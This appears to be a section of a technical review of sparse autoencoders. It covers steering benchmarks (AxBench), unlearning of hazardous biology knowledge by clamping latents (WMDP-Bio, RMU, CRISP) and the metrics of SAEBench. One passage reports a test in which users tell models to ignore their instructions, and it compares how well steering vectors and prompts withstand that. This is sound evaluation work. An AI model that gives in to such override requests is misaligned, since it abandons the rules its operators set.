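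## Whether better-chosen latents close the steering gap

AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, and it steered toward each concept with the latent whose description it came from. Defenders of SAEs reply that many of these latents were poor choices. Some detect a concept in the text but have little effect on what the model writes next, and others have descriptions that misstate what they do. If so, the SAE's low average on AxBench is a poor measure of how well its best latents steer. Several groups have since tried to pick those latents in advance. Their scores were clearly higher but still below those of prompting, and part of the increase came from changes in what they measured.

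### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input latents, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output latents, which mainly change what the model writes. To tell them apart, they first need a guess at what a latent stands for. They get it from the logit lens, which treats a direction inside the model as if it were the final activation and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

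$$\ell(d_i) = W_{unembed}^\top\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, LN is the model's final normalisation step, and $W_{unembed}$ is the matrix that turns a final activation into token scores. The 20 highest-scoring tokens serve as the latent's meaning. For one latent in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the top five tokens are all forms of the word "hair".

The input score uses texts that strongly activate the latent. It is the share of the most activating tokens that are also on the list of 20. For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. They then look at the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next word, and compute

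$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{amplified} - P_{normal}$$

where $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability. The calculation takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU and needs no labelled examples.

The "hair" latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it makes the model continue "She saw a" by describing a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". A latent in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot makes the model repeat "school" as if the previous word had been "primary".

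Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often produced words that go with the concept instead of the concept itself. A latent for "contact", for example, filled the text with "lenses".

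Discarding latents with low output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained words from the latent's list of 20. This is weak evidence, because the output score and the success measure both depend on that list. AxBench is a better test, since its judge doesn't use the list.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

Arad and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B toward AxBench's concepts using the same latents as AxBench, then left out the latents with low output scores.

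| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes the improvement as nearly threefold, which is correct if one compares the bottom row with the top row. But about three quarters of that increase at layer 31, and a little under a third at layer 20, was present before any latents were removed. In the paper's measurements, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

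Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher starting point may come from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer and then averages over answers, while Arad and colleagues average each score over a concept's five answers and then take the harmonic mean.

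The order matters a lot for weak steering. Suppose one answer scores 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Both answers fail, and AxBench's order gives 0 because each answer's harmonic mean is 0. The other order first averages the scores across answers, which gives 1, 1 and 2, and then takes their harmonic mean, which is 1.2. This order can never give a lower score than AxBench's, so the filtered SAE scores have an advantage over the rival scores that the paper copies from AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and kept AxBench's order, their results were largely consistent with AxBench's.

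Even with this advantage, the filtered latents do not match the supervised methods as closely as the paper suggests. It reports that they reach 90.7% of the best representation-based method's score at layer 20. That percentage fits a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 there. The filtered latents do beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401. The paper's comparison leaves out LoReFT, which also edits activations and scored above 0.76 at both layers.

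More seriously, dropping a latent also drops its AxBench concept. The filtered score is an average over only the concepts that the SAE can steer, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. In the random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. Someone who has to steer toward a particular concept can't skip it just because its latent is weak, so the unfiltered row is the better estimate for them unless the SAE has another latent for the same concept that steers better. Arad and colleagues did not search for one.

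The filter is still useful to someone who wants latents that steer and doesn't mind which concepts they cover. It also helps researchers avoid concluding that the model does not represent a concept just because an input latent failed to steer it.

### Clear descriptions are a weak guide

Most people who steer with an SAE pick a latent because its description is clear. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a good rule. They trained 30 SAEs for each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, covering five designs and six levels of L0 between about 50 and 820. For 100 latents from each SAE, they measured interpretability with SAEBench's auto-interpretation score and steering with AxBench's procedure, then averaged both scores for each SAE.

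They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of SAEs, one asks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. With no ties, the coefficient is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across 4,005 pairs of SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.298 between interpretability and steering performance (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The more interpretable SAE was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and was not statistically significant at any L0 of 80 or more.

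Choosing single latents by interpretability worked less well. When Wang and colleagues steered with only the most interpretable tenth of latents, the score fell by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen. A latent for the symbol pi had a perfect interpretability score but a steering score of 0.

One of their opposite examples is less convincing. A latent described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" scored 1.32 for steering, higher than the average for prompting. Nearly any sentence contains such words, so the judge could easily find the concept. Latents with vague descriptions may steer well on AxBench partly for this reason, which would weaken the measured link between interpretability and steering.

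Wang and colleagues also propose their own way to select latents. They amplify a latent on a neutral prompt and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes:

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{amplified} + \log p_{normal}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of the most likely token in that run. If amplifying a latent raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is about −1.1. They look for latents with large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure does not depend on which token the latent promotes, so the logit lens need not have found the latent's correct meaning.

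| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The middle row independently supports Arad and colleagues, since their output score raised steering by more than 70% on all three models under AxBench's usual scoring. The absolute level was much lower than theirs, however. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, selection by output score gave 0.255 here and 0.546 in their test. The scoring explains only part of this difference, because the SAEs, concepts and threshold also differed.

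Wang and colleagues report that their measure improves on the output score by 52.52%. That is the difference in percentage points between two average gains over unselected latents, 127.6% and 75.1%. The scores in the table are about 30% higher on average with their measure than with the output score. Because they kept the best-steering of several groups of top-ranked latents for each SAE, and the smallest groups had only one latent for each direction of change, some of the gain is probably luck.

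After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering almost disappeared ($\tau$ = 0.08). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability does not matter among the best steering latents. But scores based on a handful of latents are noisier, and noise alone would push $\tau$ toward zero.

Both selection measures rely on one neutral prompt, which is a problem if a latent's effect depends on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. A latent's effects rarely followed one consistent direction. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly structured effects, but usually along several directions. Latents that help with operations such as copying an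 earlier word had scattered effects. This evidence is indirect, because steering amplifies a latent instead of removing it, but it suggests testing a latent on several prompts before relying on it.

Other recent work looks for easier or better ways to select latents. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses only the decoder weights to predict how hard a latent is to steer, based on how close its direction lies to those of other latents. The rank correlation reached about 0.55 in magnitude under the best conditions, but it was weaker in deep layers, where Arad and colleagues found most output latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Adding latents whose directions resemble that of a trained probe can help, but training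 the probe requires labels.

### Matching latents to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) changed the labels as well as the latents. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran the posts through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents that fire on posts with a given tag, instead of asking a language model to describe each latent.

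For each post, they compute the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active. The latent "predicts" the tag if this fraction is above a threshold $\tau$ (unrelated to Kendall's coefficient). Comparing predictions with the real tags gives the number of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), and these give a calibrated F1 score:

$$F1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

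Here $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag and $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference share. Ordinary F1, where $c = 1$, tends to be higher for common tags, so it is unsuitable for comparing matches across tags. The factor $c$ adjusts the false positives to what they would be if every tag had share $\pi_0$.

Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalizes false positives heavily. In an invented example where 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", $c$ is about 10.

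| Latent | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires readily | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fires cautiously | 40 | 2 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Ordinary F1 is higher for the first latent, and calibrated F1 is higher for the second. The paper bases its choice of score on how people tag. A user may mention Europe in a post about PhD applications without tagging it "Europe", so a Europe latent that fires on the post seems to be wrong. A strict score favours thresholds that count only posts where the topic is prominent, which match the tags better.

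They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best latent-tag pairs. To steer, they clamp the latent at one of 20 strengths. They choose each pair's strength by cross-validation on 20 instructions, so each choice is based on 15 instructions, compared with five in AxBench.

They developed the method on layer 32 with seven of the forums. They kept layer 17 out of development, along with the forums on chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics. This makes it unlikely that the results come only from tuning to one layer and a few topics. It does not show that the method works on other models, and when they tried Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, they could not steer it well.

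On several sparse SAEs, with an L0 of about 10, the selected latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which got roughly 0.6 on this model. Using less sparse SAEs made little difference. The output score added only a modest amount. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so picking different latents helped even without new labels.

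*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* describes SAE steering as "still not fully competitive with prompting", the simplest baseline. The title fits difference-in-means and linear probes better, since both scored well below LoRA on AxBench. However, Jørgensen and Hansen took those scores from AxBench and did not run the methods on the Stack Exchange tags.

The simpler tags raised the score for prompting too, and they might have done the same for LoRA and difference-in-means. An SAE score near LoRA's therefore means that SAEs on simpler tags did about as well as LoRA on harder ones.

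The SAE does better on concept scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the gap to prompting mostly closed there, so the selected latents usually do produce the topic they are labelled with. Most of the remaining gap comes from damage to the rest of the answer. With the "China" latent, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored 2 for the concept and 0 overall. With the "alcohol" latent, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm that a latent has been labelled correctly.

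Their method has the same coverage problem as the output-score filter, because it scores only the tags for which the SAE has a good latent. It also needs labels, at least 50 tagged posts per topic plus many untagged ones, compared with 144 examples per concept for AxBench's supervised methods. Needing this many labels removes much of the advantage of training an SAE without them. But one can still use a single labelled collection to name many latents at once, and the same SAE for every topic.

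### Stronger supervised rivals

Supervised steering methods improved along with SAE steering. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors on AxBench's concepts with their RePS objective. They also retrained vectors with AxBench's original objective, after searching over settings, and randomly varied the steering strength during training.

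| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Steering vector, original objective, retuned | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 (more lenient scoring, fewer concepts) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Steering vector, original objective, as in AxBench | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The two rows for the original objective show very different scores. AxBench's supervised vector became one of the better methods when it was trained the same way with better settings. AxBench therefore understated at least one supervised baseline by far more than anyone has shown it understated SAEs. A comparison is unfair if it improves the SAE's latents but leaves the baselines at their 2025 scores.

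Prompting remains a reliable baseline. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* rebuilt AxBench's steering prompts, which average 93 tokens, and got 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B, almost exactly the original score. Prompting also keeps its lead on larger models. On 100 concepts, Wu, Yu and colleagues report 1.547 for prompting and 1.269 for a RePS vector on Gemma 3 27B.

Prompting is weaker when a user tries to override it. In another test, Wu, Yu and colleagues measured how well models avoided 20 behaviours, such as breaking a formatting rule, when the user told them to ignore their instructions. On Gemma 3 27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for a prompt placed before the user's request and 0.135 for one placed after it. Steering is more promising for this task than for adding topics to answers, but the test did not include an SAE.

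A fairer test of the reply would fix a list of concepts before anyone looks at the SAE and give every method the same labelled examples. The SAE could use any latent, chosen by any of these rules, but concepts without a good latent would still count toward the SAE's average. Prompting and retuned steering vectors would run on the same list with the same judge. SAEs would probably do better than they did on AxBench, but judging by the scores so far, they would probably still score below both baselines.

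## Removing knowledge and separating attributes in SAEBench

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, without harming the model's other abilities. SAEs seemed well suited to this because someone who finds the latents for a dangerous topic could suppress them and know which parts of the activation the edit changes, whereas fine-tuning changes thousands of weights that nobody can interpret. However, fine-tuning outperformed SAEs in the first published comparison. Later methods did better, and SAEBench turned the original procedure into one of its eight scores.

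### Clamping latents to remove hazardous biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used WMDP-Bio, 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. A low score after editing the model counts as success. Since a model can get about 25% by guessing, they kept only the questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 questions for the older of their two small Gemma models. They measured side effects by accuracy on four subjects (US history, geography, computer science and human aging) in MMLU, a general exam for language models, and by the rise in prediction loss on ordinary web text.

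Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run the SAE on a forget set of weapons-related biology texts and on a retain set of Wikipedia text.
2. Discard every latent that fires on more than a small share of the retain tokens, such as 1%.
3. Of the remaining latents, keep the 10, 20 or 50 that fire most often on the forget set.
4. While the model runs, set each of these latents to a fixed negative value on every token where it fires.

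The value in step 4 has to be negative, because setting a latent to zero had no noticeable effect. In one case study, the team clamped a latent for evolution and adaptation, whose activation never exceeded 10.9 in a large sample of the questions. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the right answer to a test question a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall at around −10, and at about −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. The edit therefore pushes the activation far in the opposite direction instead of just deleting the latent's contribution, and this push may confuse the model about the topic without removing what it knows.

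Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights of three layers. One part of RMU's loss pushes activations on the forget set toward a random direction, and another keeps activations on the retain set as they were. On Gemma 2 2B, the two methods lowered the WMDP-Bio score by similar amounts. Clamping lowered accuracy more on the unrelated MMLU questions, though it seemed to raise the loss on web text less. They concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve a great deal before SAEs could match fine-tuning.

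They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by clamping a random latent whenever a chosen one fired. This made unlearning much worse on Gemma 2 2B. It made no difference on the older Gemma 2B, so the SAE had only detected when to intervene, and a large push in any direction would have worked as well.

### Clamping only when a trigger fires

A latent for infections also fires on a harmless question about the immune system, and step 4 damages the answer every time. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, first decide whether the whole prompt belongs to the forbidden topic. For a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens and a chosen set of latents $S$, they compute

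$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some latent in } S \text{ fires on token } t\big]$$

which is the share of tokens on which any of the latents fires. They set the threshold so that 95% of the retain texts fall below it. Above the threshold, they clamp all the latents in $S$ on every token, and below it they change nothing. In an invented case with a threshold of 0.10, a history question in which 2 of 50 tokens trigger a latent has a $\rho$ of 0.04 and goes through untouched. A virology question with 20 such tokens has a $\rho$ of 0.40, so the edit applies.

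SAEBench tested Gemma 2 2B on the 522 WMDP-Bio questions that the model answered correctly in every ordering of the answer choices. Each row shows the setting with the lowest WMDP-Bio score among those that kept at least 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy.

| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% |
| Clamping, as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
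| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Clamping with a trigger | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The trigger brought the score close to chance. But none of the four MMLU subjects is biology, so a trigger that blocked every biology question would appear to have almost no side effects. One of their own experiments suggests that this matters. They clamped the top 20 results of a Neuronpedia search for latents described as being about "Biology", without using any forget or retain texts, and this also beat RMU.

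Their results on MUSE, a benchmark whose forget and retain sets overlap, are better evidence. One of its tasks is to forget the Harry Potter books while keeping the contents of a fan wiki about them. Clamping with a trigger removed 94.7% of the measured knowledge of the books without lowering accuracy on the wiki. RMU removed 3.9%. The clamped model's score for reproducing the text word for word fell by only 44.7%.

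In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) also made clamping conditional. In their best variant, they clamp a latent described as relating to refusal when a separate biology latent rises above a small threshold. Their scores cover all the questions, including those the model did not reliably know.

| Gemma 2 2B, base version | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
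|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping with a raised threshold | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamping the refusal latent | 27.2% | 53.5% |

They claim that the refusal clamp narrowly beat RMU on a combined score, 0.823 to 0.807. Its hazardous score was 4.3 points lower than RMU's, but its general score was also 4.8 points lower. That looks more like another point on the same trade-off than a better method. They also acknowledge that their method had a small advantage, because they chose its latents by contrast with harmless biology texts but trained RMU with Wikipedia as its retain set.

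Li, Duan and colleagues took the trigger idea furthest. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) drops clamping altogether. A logistic regression on SAE latents scores the text as the model writes it, and when the score is high enough, the answer becomes "I don't know". If that reply leaks nothing, then

$$\text{average leakage} \le \epsilon_f\,L_{max}, \qquad \text{average damage} \le \epsilon_r\,U_{max}$$

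where $\epsilon_f$ is the share of forbidden cases that the detector misses, $\epsilon_r$ is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and $L_{max}$ and $U_{max}$ are the worst possible leakage and damage. A detector that misses 3% of forbidden cases leaks at most 3% of the maximum. The method's quality is therefore almost entirely the quality of its detector.

Li and colleagues list four baselines, all of which edit the model's weights. Muhamed and colleagues compare their trigger with five such methods and with the original clamping. Neither paper lists a trigger built from a dense probe among its baselines, although dense probes have usually beaten SAE probes as detectors. The results therefore support the claim that blocking a topic at run time works better than trying to remove it from the weights, but they are weak evidence that the blocking needs an SAE.

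Run-time methods also leave the knowledge in the model. Anyone who has the weights can switch the intervention off, so these methods suit models that people reach only through a company's servers. Unlearning by fine-tuning can also be undone. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on the WMDP-Bio questions, it soon regained the lost accuracy and ended up above the fine-tuned original. The protection from clamping with a trigger lasted longer, but it also eroded.

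### Using latents to guide fine-tuning

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) use the SAE only during training. They find latents that fire much more on the hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field, then fine-tune the model with LoRA so that these latents stay inactive on the hazardous texts. Two other loss terms keep the activations close to their original values on harmless texts and on a few sentences about the topic. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses a similar method, arguing that run-time steering distorts the activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

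Ashuach and colleagues also measured accuracy on high-school and college biology, which the earlier comparisons on WMDP-Bio had not covered.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, unedited | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
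| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |

On Llama, CRISP lowered scores on ordinary biology by less than 3 points, while RMU lowered them by 9. Every method was tuned on one half of the questions and tested on the other, so this is the most convincing result for SAEs in unlearning. It still doesn't isolate the SAE's contribution, because RMU changes the whole activation and CRISP changes only a few directions in it, so part of the gain may come from the narrower edit. Testing a version of CRISP that suppresses probe directions instead of latents would show whether it does.

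### What SAEBench covers

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench mainly to compare SAE designs. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on the residual stream of two models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from about 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score come from the design, the number of latents and the sparsity.

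Two of the eight scores are familiar proxy metrics, loss recovered and auto-interpretation. A third measures feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples because a more specific latent fires instead. For the unlearning score, SAEBench repeats the clamping procedure of Farrell and colleagues with 16 combinations of settings for each SAE. It reports the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the combinations with an MMLU accuracy above 0.99. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, those from early layers did best on this score, and those from the latest layer tested scored near zero at every width.

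The other four scores are sparse probing, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL. They measure whether concepts fall into separate, small groups of latents.

#### Sparse probing

SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession from a short biography or recognising a document's language. For each task, it averages every latent over the tokens of a text and trains a $k$-sparse probe on the latents whose means differ most between the two classes. The score is the probe's accuracy on 1,000 test texts.

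Suppose $k = 1$, the task is to spot French documents, and the selected latent is high on 480 of 500 French texts and 10 of 500 others. The probe classifies 480 + 490 = 970 of the 1,000 texts correctly, so it scores 0.97. If the SAE had split French into one latent for news and another for parliamentary speeches, a probe using either latent alone would score much lower.

#### Spurious correlation removal

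Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates a task called SHIFT, in which a person repairs a biased classifier by deleting the latents that look irrelevant to its job. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model. SAEBench makes the choice with a probe, which takes less compute and avoids the language model's biases. It works like this:

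1. Train a classifier to separate professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. It learns gender along with profession.
2. Train another probe to predict gender, and find the latents that contribute most to its output, usually 20 of them.
3. Set those latents to zero and run the biased classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession.

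The score is

$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

where $A_{base}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced biographies, $A_{abl}$ its accuracy after the deletion, and $A_{oracle}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If the three are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, so deleting the latents repaired 40% of the damage. An SAE scores badly if it spreads gender over hundreds of latents, and also if its gender latents carry information about profession.

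#### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data with a built-in correlation. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any set of texts that fall into several classes. It trains one probe per class, finds the latents that matter most to each, and deletes one group at a time. Deleting the latents for dentists should ruin the dentist probe and leave the others alone. Invented numbers for three professions:

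| Latents deleted | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accountant | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Dentist | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Filmmaker | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

If $A_j$ is the accuracy of probe $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the deletion of class $i$'s latents, the score is

$$S_{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

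The probes lose 0.30 on average when their own latents go and about 0.007 when another class's go, so the score is about 0.29. (The SAEBench paper prints the two differences the other way round, which would give a good SAE a negative score, although the text treats high scores as good.)

#### RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) created RAVEL to compare five families of interpretability methods on Llama 2 7B. The benchmark contains facts about entities such as cities and Nobel laureates, and a method has to change the model's answers about one attribute of an entity without changing its answers about the others.

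SAEBench's test for separating attributes encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, and a trained mask decides which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the edited latents back into an activation, and the model continues from there. If the mask has picked out the latents for country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Suppose the country changes as intended in 70 of 100 prompts and the language stays the same in 90 of 100. The score is then the average of 0.70 and 0.90, or 0.80. Unlike SCR and TPP, this test leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02.

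### Better reconstruction, mixed results elsewhere

At an L0 below 100, the seven designs had a clear order on reconstruction. BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, came first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and the original ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine concepts at the same time, were fifth on reconstruction but best on five of the eight metrics at an L0 between 40 and 200: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues put the Matryoshka lead over other designs at 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption.

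Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents also had mixed effects. Loss recovered and auto-interpretation improved for every design, but SCR got worse for most of them, and only Matryoshka generally improved on it. A developer who judged SAEs by reconstruction alone would have preferred wide BatchTopK SAEs and missed the decline in SCR.

Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than its rivals, and wide ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, had the best scores of all on sparse probing with one latent. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model hardly represents concepts like profession.

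The best L0 also varied by task. Auto-interpretation scores often improved at low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores were better above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise against averaging the scores, which differ in scale and noise.

### Which tasks include a method that is not an SAE

Most of SAEBench ranks SAEs against one another, so those parts cannot show that SAEs lose to simple baselines, although people often cite the suite as evidence that they do. Every chart includes principal components as a baseline, with each component treated as a latent. But all 2,304 components are active on every token, so they reconstruct the activation perfectly and have no sparsity. They are not a realistic alternative to SAEs for unlearning.

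| Task | Reference other than principal components | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A probe on $k$ single entries of the residual stream, accuracy 0.65 | SAEs do much better |
| Auto-interpretation | Neurons and single entries of the residual stream | SAEs do much better |
| RAVEL | A supervised method, score 0.87 | The score that an SAE should aim for |
| SCR | A probe trained on the right labels, which defines a score of 1 | Ranks SAEs only |
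| TPP | None | Ranks SAEs only |
| Unlearning | None, not even RMU | Ranks SAEs only |
| Feature absorption | A supervised probe, which defines the right answer | Ranks SAEs only |
| Loss recovered | The unedited model, which defines a score of 1 | Ranks SAEs only |

The two clear wins for SAEs are over weak baselines, since single neurons and entries of the residual stream rarely represent one concept. The sparse-probing test doesn't include a dense probe. Karvonen and colleagues write that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks and refer to an appendix, but the only score for such a method there is the 0.87 on RAVEL. That score comes from combining the mask with Distributed Alignment Search, which trains its own directions to carry each attribute. A version of that search was also the best method in the original comparison by Huang and colleagues.

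The evidence that SAEs lose to simple baselines therefore comes from the tests with dense probes, prompting and supervised steering vectors. SAEBench better supports the narrower claim that reconstruction quality is a poor guide when choosing among SAEs.

### Supervised dictionaries on a known circuit

The RAVEL reference shows roughly how well any method could separate attributes. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) built a similar reference for a task that researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task is to finish sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a basket to" with the name that occurs only once. Three attributes determine what the model does: the indirect object (Anna), the repeated subject (Tom) and which of the two names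 came first.

Makelov and colleagues used labels to build a dictionary with one feature for each possible value of each attribute. An activation from the circuit is then roughly

$$x \approx b + u_{Anna} + v_{Tom} + w_{Anna\ first}$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and the other three are features from the dictionary. As few as three active features gave a good approximation at every location in the circuit. Replacing one feature was enough for a precise edit. To change the indirect object from Anna to Maria, one swaps $u_{Anna}$ for $u_{Maria}$ and leaves the rest alone.

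This kind of reference rules out one explanation for an SAE's failures, that the model does not represent the concepts as a few directions at that layer. A good sparse dictionary exists for this circuit, so an SAE that cannot make the same edits has failed to learn one. A RAVEL score of 0.87 supports the same reasoning for facts about cities and laureates, but only at the layer where the supervised method reached that score.

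The method requires someone to know the attributes and label them first. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to scale, and for most of what a language model does, nobody has a list of attributes.

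## How far the benchmark scores can be trusted

The score differences reported so far range from large, such as the one between prompting and SAE steering on AxBench, to small, such as those between SAE designs on SAEBench. Whether a difference can be trusted depends on whether the same SAE would get the same score again, whether better SAEs score higher, and whether an SAE with random parts would score just as well.

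Two studies from 2026 made these checks. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited six of SAEBench's scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose weights they had partly fixed at random values.

One of the six audited scores, sae-probes, is SAEBench's version of the 113-dataset test by Kantamneni and colleagues. SAEBench's original sparse-probing score uses only five datasets and, unlike sae-probes, doesn't use cross-validation to set the strength of the probe's penalty.

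### Scoring the same SAE five times

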